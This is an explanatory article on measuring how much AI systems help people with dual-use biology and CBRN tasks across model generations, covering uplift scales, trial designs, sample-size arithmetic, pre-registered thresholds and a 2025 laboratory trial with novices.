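# Tracking AI uplift across model generations with repeated identical protocols

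## What an uplift study measures and why one study cannot show a trend

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with access to an AI system than without it. Safety researchers run these studies mainly on dual-use tasks, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, someone who can troubleshoot a failed experiment with a virus could use that skill to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Most of the concern is about biology, with less about chemistry and cyber security.

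Companies use the results when deciding how to release a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For that decision, a company needs to know how much one model helps at one moment. Anyone planning further ahead also needs to know how fast the help is growing, which requires repeating the study as new models appear.

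### The trial and its arms

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, that work under different conditions. They give everyone the same tasks and time limit, then compare the scores. The simplest design has an AI arm, whose members may use the AI system under test, and a control arm, whose members may not and usually have ordinary internet access instead. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference in scores to the AI. If participants chose their own arm, the AI arm would attract people who already know these tools, and they might have scored higher even without the AI.

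The average performance of the AI arm is the assisted level. Uplift is what remains after subtracting the control arm's performance:

uplift = assisted level − control level

If 30% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm complete a task, the uplift is 20 percentage points. This is the effect of *offering* people the AI, since participants in the AI arm count even if they never open the chat window. Uplift is negative when the control arm does better.

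Not everyone defines uplift this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, collects the competing definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) meant help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it for the change in a *model's* own performance from one version to the next. OpenAI's usage can confuse anyone tracking a trend, because a chart of model scores can look much like a chart of human gains.

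### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put directly to a model. Unlike an uplift study, it has no user and no control level to subtract, and either difference can be large.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several chat models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group searched the web with AI summaries switched off. On a virology test, the novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, an uplift of about 0.23.

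The models' own scores would have been a poor guide to how well novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253, about half as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone (0.278 versus 0.211). That result is somewhat suspect because a few participants had found the questions posted online. The written tests also had only ten participants, each of whom answered many questions.

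The AI made no visible difference on one task, a long virology design problem. The AI arm scored 0.534 and the control arm 0.582, a gap well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. They had also given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, giving participants one extra document in a repeated study can remove most of an effect, even if the models are just as capable.

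We cannot infer how much uplift has increased from the rise in benchmark scores between one model and the next. The gain may be lost when people interact with the model, or the control arm may also be improving for unrelated reasons.

### Three scales, and how they disagree

A wave is one complete run of the study at one date. Suppose researchers run two waves some years apart and get the success rates in the first two rows below.

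| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 10% | 40% |
| Success with AI | 30% | 70% |
| Difference | 20 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| Odds ratio | about 3.9 | 3.5 |

The difference is the assisted level minus the control level, and the ratio is one divided by the other. The odds ratio takes slightly more work. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a success rate of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With assisted level *a* and control level *c*, the odds ratio is

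$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{c/(1-c)}$$

which gives 0.43/0.11 ≈ 3.9 in wave 1 and 2.33/0.67 = 3.5 in wave 2.

The table contains no arithmetic errors, but whether uplift rose depends on the measure used. The difference grew by half, the ratio fell by more than 40%, and the odds ratio fell slightly.

The ratio had to fall from 3.0 in wave 1, because once 40% of the control arm succeed, it cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone with AI succeeds. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The AI cut failures from 90% to 70% in wave 1, a 22% reduction, and from 60% to 30% in wave 2, a 50% reduction. Counted that way, the relative effect of the AI more than doubled. The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping successes for failures only inverts it, but few people have an intuition for what it means.

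An odds ratio is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control arm, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. *Distributional interaction*, an epidemiology paper on this problem, explains that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when an outcome is rare, and overstates it more as the outcome becomes common. If a later wave found the same odds ratio with a control accuracy of 40%, accuracy with AI would be about 73%, only 1.8 times as high.

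Public health researchers faced the same problem long ago, when they tried to judge whether health gaps between groups were widening. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities* that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes more common, or rarer, in both groups at once. This could well happen in a series of uplift studies, since the control level may rise along with the assisted level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, which deals with maternal and child health, treats absolute and relative measures as complementary rather than inconsistent.

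According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if a treatment and a second factor both affect an outcome, the size of the treatment's effect must vary with the second factor on at least one scale. Here the treatment is the AI and the second factor is the date. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. So if AI helps and the control level has moved between waves, uplift has changed on some scale. A finding that uplift changed therefore means little unless the researchers name the scale, preferably before they see the data.

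For misuse, the difference in success rates is probably the best main scale, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes, which is what a defender worries about. It is still sensible to publish the success rates of both arms, so that any reader can work out the other scales. This is less common than it should be, at least in health research, where Harper, King and Young (2013) note in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* that empirical studies often leave out either the absolute or the relative measure.

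### Three questions that a series might answer

Within a single study both arms work in the same months, with the same kind of recruits and the same state of the internet. That is why the comparison between them is fair, and it is also why the study contains no information about change. With a second wave the change in uplift is

(assisted level 2 − assisted level 1) − (control level 2 − control level 1)

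which in the example is 40 − 30 = 10 points. The trouble is that the model is only one of the things that moved. The people in wave 2 may be better at prompting, the chat window may accept photographs that the old one did not, and the web may hold better tutorials. What researchers should do about this depends on what they want to know, and there are at least three different things they might want to know.

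To measure how much better a new model is for the same people, a study should keep everything except the model constant. Suppose the success rate among assisted participants rose 40 points, from 30% in wave 1 to 70% in wave 2. Suppose also that some wave 2 participants had used the wave 1 model, and 55% of them had succeeded. The new model would then account for 15 points of the rise, and changes in the people and their surroundings would account for the other 25. Without a wave 2 group using the old model, researchers cannot separate these effects, however large the two waves are.

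Another question is how much today's people gain from today's systems. To answer it, participants should have current habits, the AI arm should get the current product, and the control arm the current web. The 20 and 30 points in the table measure this gain directly. This is the natural question for judging present risk, but the measured gain can rise even if the models have not changed, because users have improved.

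A model can stay in use long after its release, so a decision about release has to allow for users who are more skilled with it than anyone was on launch day. A trial at launch with untrained novices will tend to underestimate how much those users could gain. The molecular biology result above, 0.253 for novices with AI against 0.492 for models alone, suggests that people can have a lot of room to improve at using a model, though it cannot show how much they would improve.

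### What practitioners say about comparing waves

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, current version May 2026), an interview study led by RAND, is the fullest account of these problems from people who have run uplift studies. The researchers approached 53 experts and interviewed the 16 who agreed, for 30 to 70 minutes each, in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, one in government, one at an AI company and one elsewhere. Together they discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns.

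Two team members coded each transcript, and the team then sorted the material into nine methodological challenges. One is interpreting results across models and time, which Paskov and colleagues class as an old problem of experiments that AI makes more severe. The practitioners' complaint is partly about cost. If a reviewer asks how a different model would have done, researchers need to run a new trial with new people to find out, because an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun", as one expert put it.

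Cost is a smaller obstacle to repeating a study than changes in the participants. A researcher can put the same benchmark questions to ten models in an afternoon, and one model's attempt won't affect another's, but people who have done a task once are no longer novices at it. Fresh recruits would be new to the task, but those recruited in a later year will have spent longer with AI tools. Another expert observed that even calling back the same group after six months would not restore the original conditions, because its members would by then be more used to working with language models.

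One interviewee from an independent research institution said that studies often conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would do after a few more years of practice, and that safety decisions usually depend on the latter. Another interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem: if every study compares the new model with an up-to-date reference point, each step looks small and the total rise in what people can do goes unnoticed. This is one more reason to report the assisted level next to the uplift.

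The sample is limited because interviewees recommended further interviewees, 14 of the 16 worked at US institutions, and only one represented the companies that run many of these tests. The paper is more useful as a catalogue of problems that practitioners have run into than as evidence of how often they occur.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of trial runs with volunteers, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It argues that these studies should instead provide a rich description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one answer. The objection to yes/no tests seems right for tracking change. If wave 1 finds no significant uplift and wave 2 does, uplift has not necessarily grown, since the two estimates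 may be almost identical. But description alone cannot distinguish an uplift of 20 points from one of 30. That requires an estimate with a margin of error, which a description can then help explain.

### What a fixed protocol must write down

The protocol is the written, fixed description of how to run the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a useful test of whether a study has specified enough. The study's result should fit into one sentence that names the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison condition and the study period. In a series, the sentences for any two waves should differ only where the researchers meant them to, because any other difference could also explain the trend.

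The document's 33 guidelines cover single studies, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Most of them carry over to repeated studies all the same. Together with the reporting advice of McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, they suggest that a protocol should settle at least the following:

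- The tasks, the time limits, and every document or piece of equipment that participants receive.
- Who counts as a novice (or an expert), where the researchers recruit, what they pay, and how they measure participants' experience with AI before assigning them to an arm.
- The exact model version, the interface and its tools, and whether the safeguards are active.
- Any training in the use of AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to both arms, because training for the AI arm alone may pass on some biology along with the prompting tips.
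- What the control arm may use, and how the researchers check that it used nothing else.
- How graders score the work without knowing who had AI, which single outcome is the main one, and on which scale the researchers will express uplift.
- Which participants the analysis leaves out, and how it treats those who ignored their assigned condition.

Some of these items cannot stay the same. A series that tests new models has to change the model version, so the protocol must fix a rule for choosing it, such as "the most capable model on general sale on the day recruitment opens". For the control arm, the protocol can likewise list permitted websites by name or allow whatever an ordinary search turns up that year. Fixing items by name is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while fixing them by rule is better for measuring what people can do at each date. A protocol that mixes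 the two approaches without saying so will produce a trend that is unsuitable for either purpose.

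## Choosing the design and the number of participants

A protocol sets what happens within one wave, but researchers planning a series also have to decide who takes part each time, which models to use and how many people they need. These choices determine whether they can explain a rise in uplift.

### Why a plain repeat cannot explain a rise

If researchers run one wave in 2025 and an identical one in 2027, each with new participants and that year's best model, then the model, people's experience with AI and the other circumstances around the study all change over the same two years.

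If uplift rises by 20 points over two years, the yearly contributions of these three changes must add up to 10 points. Contributions of 10, 0 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 2, 5 and 3. More waves don't help separate them if each wave uses the newest model and that year's participants.

To separate the causes, researchers need at least one group whose model and test date do not normally go together. They can give a 2025 model to people in 2027, if the developer still offers it. They could also look for people in 2027 who have hardly used AI, although by then such people may be unusual in other ways.

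### New participants or the same ones

In the simplest design, researchers recruit new participants for every wave and give the AI arm the current model. No participant has seen the tasks before, and dropouts from one wave don't affect the next. This is a sound way to track what people gain from the models available at the time, but it doesn't show what caused any change between waves.

Alternatively, researchers can call back the wave 1 participants, keep everyone in their original arm and give the AI arm the new model. This makes the estimates more precise, because people differ a lot in skill and much of that variation cancels out when researchers compare each person with their own earlier score. But returning participants are no longer new to the tasks, and those in the AI arm have had practice with AI that the control arm has not had.

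Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give exact definitions for what practice does. They have in mind people such as doctors, who use a decision aid again and again. On any given occasion, they distinguish four effects:

- The global effect compares people who have had the aid every time with people who have never had it.
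- The immediate effect compares people who are getting the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had the aid every time with people who are getting it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid, after having it every time before, with people who have never had it. A negative value means that relying on the aid has made people worse at working alone.

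The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Habituation is zero on the first occasion, so the change by occasion *t* is

global(*t*) − global(1) = [immediate(*t*) − immediate(1)] + habituation(*t*)

For example, suppose uplift is 10 points in wave 1. In wave 2, the success rate is 35% among people who have never had AI, 58% among those getting it for the first time, and 65% among those who had it in both waves. Uplift for the experienced group is now 30 points, of which 23 are immediate and 7 come from habituation. Of the 20-point rise since wave 1, 13 points come from higher immediate uplift and 7 from habituation.

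Measuring all four effects requires a design that Wang and Baiocchi call a stepped double wedge. Some participants always have the aid, some never do, some gain it at each later wave and some lose it at each later wave. With three waves that makes six groups, which leaves fewer people for the main comparison. Researchers rarely use such designs. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure at all.

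Their framework assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision. They place large language models outside its formal scope, though they expect the same concepts to apply. In an uplift series the model changes between waves, so the 13 points in the example would include the effect of a better model. A group that never has AI would also have to avoid it in ordinary life for years, which few people would accept. Retesting the same people is probably more useful over a few weeks, to measure how quickly users learn, than over several years.

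### Old and new models side by side

Researchers can avoid the problem of participants differing between rounds by testing several models at once. They recruit a single group and randomly assign its members to an older model, a newer model or no AI. The arms run on the same dates with the same kind of people, so a gap between the model arms can be attributed to the models.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) used this design with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reported a larger experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. Participants in the larger experiment finished tasks about 8% faster for each year newer their model was (p ≈ 0.04).

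The quality scores of people who used the models, however, were about 4.35 on a seven-point scale whichever model they had. Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers to the analytical tasks. Those grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. Tracking only the models' grades would have wrongly predicted rising uplift in quality. The participants had only a text chat window with few tools, so the result may not hold for people using newer agents.

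Splitting 500 people evenly into 14 groups would put only about 36 in each. That is too few to compare one model with another, but Merali could still fit a line through the results for all the models by release date. The precision of such a line depends on the number of models as well as the number of people, because each model has strengths and weaknesses unrelated to its age.

A side-by-side test measures how much an old model helps people today. If users have learned to prompt well, the old model may look better now than it did at launch. The test also cannot show whether the control level has changed, since it is run on only one date. And it depends on developers keeping their old models available.

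### Linking waves with a bridging arm

The bridging design combines a repeat with a side-by-side test. In wave 1, researchers compare model A with a control arm. In wave 2, they recruit new people and assign them at random to the control arm, to the new model B or to the old model A. The wave 2 group with model A is the bridging arm. Suppose these are the success rates:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
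| Control | 30% | 35% |
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | not yet available | 65% |

The uplift from the current model rises from 10 points (40 − 30) in wave 1 to 30 points (65 − 35) in wave 2. In wave 2, model B beats model A by 15 points (65 − 50) among the same kind of people in the same months, so 15 of the 20 added points come from the newer model. The other 5 come from changes in people and their surroundings, because the uplift from model A grew from 10 points to 15 (50 − 35) though the model is the same.

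Those 5 points are a net figure, because success with model A rose by 10 points between the waves while success without AI rose by 5. Whatever changed therefore helped people with AI more than people without it. Better prompting could explain this, but so could a better chat window, unless researchers keep model A's interface as it was. The 15 points also apply only to people in wave 2. People in wave 1 might have gained less from model B because they had less practice, and researchers can no longer test this.

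Medical researchers use a similar layout in platform trials, which add new drugs while the trial is already running. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a trial in which the control group and treatment 1 run in both periods and treatment 2 runs only in the second. They wanted to know whether researchers can reuse the first period's control patients when judging treatment 2. With C for the control level and a subscript for the wave, their estimate of model B's uplift would be

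$$(B_2 - C_2) + \varrho\,[(A_1 - C_1) - (A_2 - C_2)]$$

Here ϱ is the weight of the old control group, which depends on the group sizes. If the control and model A arms are all the same size, ϱ is 0.25 and the estimate becomes 30 + 0.25 × (10 − 15) = 28.75 points. In return, the variance of the estimated control level falls by a quarter.

This method is poorly suited to a series of uplift studies. The expression in square brackets is the change in model A's uplift, with the sign reversed. A drug trial can often assume that this change is zero apart from chance, but in an uplift series it is the 5 points that researchers are trying to measure. Bofill Roig and colleagues show that the method is unbiased only if the time trend is the same in every arm and additive on the scale of the analysis. The example fails the first condition, because the control arm rose by 5 points and the model A arm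 by 10. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) proposes further ways of adjusting for time when reusing old controls, but recruiting a full control arm in every wave is safer.

Conditions can also change within a wave, because recruitment may take months. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns that time trends can bias the results if the share of participants assigned to each arm changes during recruitment. Researchers should therefore keep the shares constant. If model B comes out halfway through recruitment, they should compare its users only with participants in other arms who joined after that point.

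### How many participants each comparison needs

The usual calculation assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Researchers will then wrongly report an effect 5% of the time when the AI system has none, and will detect a real effect of the planned size 80% of the time. To meet both conditions, the true effect must be about 2.80 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power.

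If a fraction *p* of an arm succeeds, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the arm. Near a success rate of 50% this is 0.25/*n*. Uplift is the difference between two such rates, and their variances add up to 0.5/*n*. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.5}{d^2}$$

For an uplift of 20 points, *d* is 0.2 and *n* is about 98. The change in uplift between two waves involves four rates, so its variance is 1/*n* and the 0.5 in the formula becomes 1. Each of the four arms then needs about 196 people.

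| What researchers want to detect | Effect of 20 points | Effect of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in one wave | 98 per arm, 196 in all | 392 per arm, about 785 in all |
| Gap between two models tested side by side | 98 per arm, 196 in all | 392 per arm, about 785 in all |
| Change in uplift between two waves | 196 per arm per wave, about 784 in all | 785 per arm per wave, about 3,140 in all |

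So detecting a change in uplift takes four times as many participants as detecting an uplift of the same size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor of about four for any test of whether an effect differs between groups. It also recommends a stricter 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI, which raises every number in the table by about 70%, for example from 784 participants to roughly 1,330.

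Most existing studies are far smaller. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal arms has 80% power only for an uplift of 27 points or more. Two such studies, one after the other, could reliably detect only a change in uplift of about 38 points or more.

Measuring the gap between two models takes far fewer participants because it needs only two groups. A company that wants to know whether its new model helps more than its old one can skip wave 1 and test both models now. Adding a control arm the same size as the other two would raise the total from 196 participants to 294. Researchers need wave 1 when they want to know how people and their surroundings have changed.

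That part requires many participants. With 196 people in each of the five groups in the bridging example, 980 in all, the newer model's contribution would be 15 points, with a 95% margin of about 10 either way. The contribution of people and surroundings would be 5 points with a margin of 14, so it could well be zero or negative. Detecting a true effect of 5 points with 80% power would take over 12,500 people across the four groups used to estimate it. A bridging study of affordable size can show that the new model is better, but it can only rule out large effects of people and surroundings.

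There are some ways to need fewer people. One is to give each participant several tasks and analyse the average. With *m* tasks and a correlation *r* between one person's results on different tasks, the required number shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m}$$

With four tasks per person and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the required number of participants is multiplied by 0.475, which reduces it from 98 per arm to about 47. This reduction disappears if people who succeed at one task nearly always succeed at the others. It also applies only to measuring the average uplift across tasks, because the estimate for any single task is no more precise than before.

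Calling back the same people helps more, at least in theory. If a person's scores in the two waves have a correlation of 0.5, the number of participants needed per arm falls from 196 to 98. A total of 196 people then take part twice, instead of 784 people taking part once. This calculation leaves out practice effects and assumes that everyone comes back.

If researchers need 98 participants per arm and expect 20% to drop out, they should recruit 98/0.8, or about 123, per arm. Preventing dropout is better, because those who leave the control arm in frustration may differ from those who leave the AI arm. Success rates far from 50% reduce the required number (detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 59 per arm), but only if the planners have guessed the rates correctly, which they can check inexpensively with a pilot.

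*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends description over hypothesis tests. Researchers who follow this advice still need most of this arithmetic, because the precision of an uplift estimate also depends on the number of participants. With 98 people per arm, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

### How errors grow along a chain of waves

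Model A may no longer be available after several waves. Researchers can still link the models by testing A and B side by side in wave 2, B and C in wave 3, and C and D in wave 4. Adding the three differences gives an estimate of how much better D is than A, even though no group of participants used both at the same time.

Each link adds its own random error. If the links use different people and have the same standard error, the variances add up, and the standard error of the total grows with the square root of the number of links:

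$$\text{SE}_{k\ \text{links}} = \sqrt{k} \times \text{SE}_{1\ \text{link}}$$

With 98 people per arm, one link has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% margin of error of 14 points. The margin for the total is 28 points after four links and 42 after nine. To measure the total over four links as precisely as a single link, researchers would need four times as many people in every arm.

This matters less if progress is steady. Four links of 15 points add up to 60 points with a margin of 28, which is a smaller margin relative to the total than 14 is to 15. Systematic errors are worse, because they add up in full. If the older model always runs in a slightly clumsier interface that lowers its users' scores by 3 points, four links will overstate progress by 12 points, and recruiting more people won't reduce that error. A sum of gaps also mixes people from different years, because the gap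 between A and B comes from wave 2 people and the gap between C and D from wave 4 people.

If model A is still available, it is better to include it in every wave as a fixed anchor. The newest model can then be compared with A directly, however many years have passed. The drawbacks are an extra arm in each wave and the risk that the tasks become so easy with new models that the gap can no longer grow.

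Researchers can calculate the total change in uplift without chaining by subtracting wave 1 uplift from wave 5 uplift. The error then depends only on the four arms in that calculation. Chaining adds error only when researchers estimate how much of the change came from the models.

### Trend lines and pooled estimates

Researchers can fit a line to the uplift figures from three or more waves. With three evenly spaced waves, the slope of the ordinary best-fitting line is the last value minus the first, divided by two, so the middle wave does not affect it. If uplift rises by 20 points over two years and each wave has 98 people per arm, the slope is 10 points a year, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With five yearly waves, the margin falls to about 4.4 points because the series has more waves and covers four years instead of two.

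These margins are correctly calculated from the number of participants. Standard regression software often calculates them from the scatter of the points around the line instead. Three points can lie close to a line by chance, so their scatter is a poor measure of the real error.

The shape of the trend is harder to establish than its slope. Suppose three waves give an uplift of 10, 20 and 40 points. If uplift doubles each time, the next wave should show 80 points, while the best straight line predicts about 53. The middle value has a margin of error of 14 points, so it could easily be 25, where a straight line from 10 to 40 would put it. Growth must also slow eventually, because uplift cannot exceed 100% minus the control level. Anyone extrapolating from three waves should publish at least two curves that fit the data and show how much their predictions differ.

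A hierarchical Bayesian model can make better use of small samples. It treats the uplifts on different tasks as related quantities, scattered around a common average, and pulls each noisy estimate towards that average. In the simplest version, the estimate keeps this fraction of its distance from the average:

$$w = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2}$$

where *s* is the standard error of the estimate and *v* is the true spread between tasks. If both are 10 points, *w* is one half. A task with a measured uplift of 40 points, when the average is 20, then gets an estimate of 30. This is sensible if the tasks are similar, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high.

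Pooling across *waves* in the same way would be a mistake. Suppose two waves have uplifts of 10 and 30 points, and the standard error and the assumed spread between waves are both 7 points. The model would move the estimates to 15 and 25, halving the change because of the prior assumption that waves resemble each other. It is better to calculate the change on each task first and then pool the changes across tasks.

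The spread between waves is also almost impossible to estimate from two or three waves, so the answer will depend heavily on the prior, the researchers' assumptions before seeing the data. They should run the analysis with several reasonable priors and publish all the results, along with the unpooled estimates.

### Deciding in advance what change would count

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it, along with a threshold for practical importance and a public record of every later departure from the plan. Pre-registration matters more for a series than for a single study, because researchers know the wave 1 results when they plan wave 2. If they keep only the tasks on which AI helped most, they will have chosen some of those tasks because of lucky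 results, and measured uplift on them will tend to fall even if nothing has changed. Ideally, researchers register the main comparison, the scale and the threshold for the whole series before wave 1, and publish any amendment before the wave it affects.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, contains the most detailed threshold proposal so far. In the study, 527 people with little training wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, the gain is both statistically significant at the 5% level and at least 10% of the measure's range. The significance test includes a Bonferroni correction, which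 makes it stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

The gain must also meet both conditions in two separate comparisons. One is between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it. The other is between plans that people wrote without the model on day 1 and their revisions with the model on day 2. Only the gain in the radiological area met all these requirements. The developers then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

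Setting a minimum size for the gain in advance is better than arguing about it afterwards, but the rule has several weaknesses as a tool for tracking change.

Whether uplift reaches statistical significance depends on the number of participants. In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned without it. Even before the Bonferroni correction, groups of that size give 80% power only for a difference of about half a standard deviation. If scores on a 100-point measure had a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference would be 12 or 13 points, and a real gain of 10 points would usually not have been significant. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that uplift is small. A later study with more people could find a significant result with the same uplift.

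The day 2 comparison also lacks a control group. The control-only group stopped after day 1, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from a second day of work.

Other thresholds in the framework are already too low to show growth. One is met if experts judge that at least 10% of the conversations with the model contain expert-level instruction. All four areas met it, with between 19% and 69%. A later model that scored 90% would get the same result, so a series should also publish the percentages. Gupta and colleagues expect the thresholds to need recalibration as models improve. Researchers should then apply both the old and new thresholds to the same wave, so that a change in threshold isn't mistaken for a change in uplift.

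For a series, a rule based on the confidence interval for the *change* would probably work better. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a rise of 10 points matters. They could then commit to three possible conclusions:

- Uplift has risen materially if the whole 95% interval lies above 10 points.
- Uplift has not risen materially if the whole interval lies below 10 points.
- Otherwise the study has not settled the question.

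In the bridging example with 196 people per arm, the change of 20 points has an interval from about 6 to 34. Uplift has almost certainly risen, but researchers cannot tell whether it rose by more or less than 10 points. The second conclusion, that any rise is below 10 points, is even harder to reach. If uplift has not changed, researchers need about 3,140 people in total for an 80% chance of reaching it.

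Many series will therefore produce inconclusive results, and the plan should specify how to respond to them. If a decision-maker restricts a model only after a statistically significant rise, a developer can avoid restrictions by running small studies. For severe misuse, it seems wiser to act as if the true rise is at the upper end of the interval until better data arrive. The developer then has a reason to pay for a larger study, which could narrow the interval and justify relaxing the restrictions.

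Repeated testing also produces false positives. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing changes. Researchers can lower this chance by using a stricter level for each wave, which requires more participants, or by naming in advance the one or two waves at which they will make a formal decision.

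## Choosing and scoring tasks that can be reused for years

Even a series with enough participants will fail if its tasks stop measuring the same thing. A task can be too hard or too easy to show a change, its answers can leak, and graders can become stricter or more lenient over time. The research non-profit Active Site ran a laboratory trial in 2025 that is a natural first wave for a series, but its tasks were too hard.

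### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Everyone received a four-hour introduction to using AI, and then 77 people went into the AI arm and 76 into the control arm. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers told them what to produce but not how to do it.

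The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production (with a harmless virus) and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production make up the core sequence, which stands in for the main work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

Both arms could use the internet. The AI arm could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who scored and analysed the work did not know who had AI. Participants labelled their samples with a secret code, two couriers with no part in the scoring collected them, and staff measured samples from both arms in mixed batches.

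| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was larger, 80% against 63% (p = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out.

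Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to pool all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). An estimate of 2 in a later wave could therefore still be compatible with no change in AI's effect.

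In its summary of the results, Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the trial, and invites funders and research institutions to take part. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team proposes running such trials about every six months. The trial could also run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear, if decision-makers needed constant evidence. Neither document announces a second wave or names a funder for one.

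The first wave cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to the METR post, skilled staff are scarcer than money, and most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This holds if the new model only joins the list that participants can choose from, but comparing it with an older model requires a separate arm with its own participants.

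### Tasks that are too hard

The effect of a better model barely shows when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails (a floor) or so easy that nearly everyone succeeds (a ceiling). Suppose a better model doubles people's odds of success. If 50% succeeded before, 67% succeed now, a rise of 17 points. But a success rate of 5% rises only to 9.5%, and a rate of 95% only to 97.4%.

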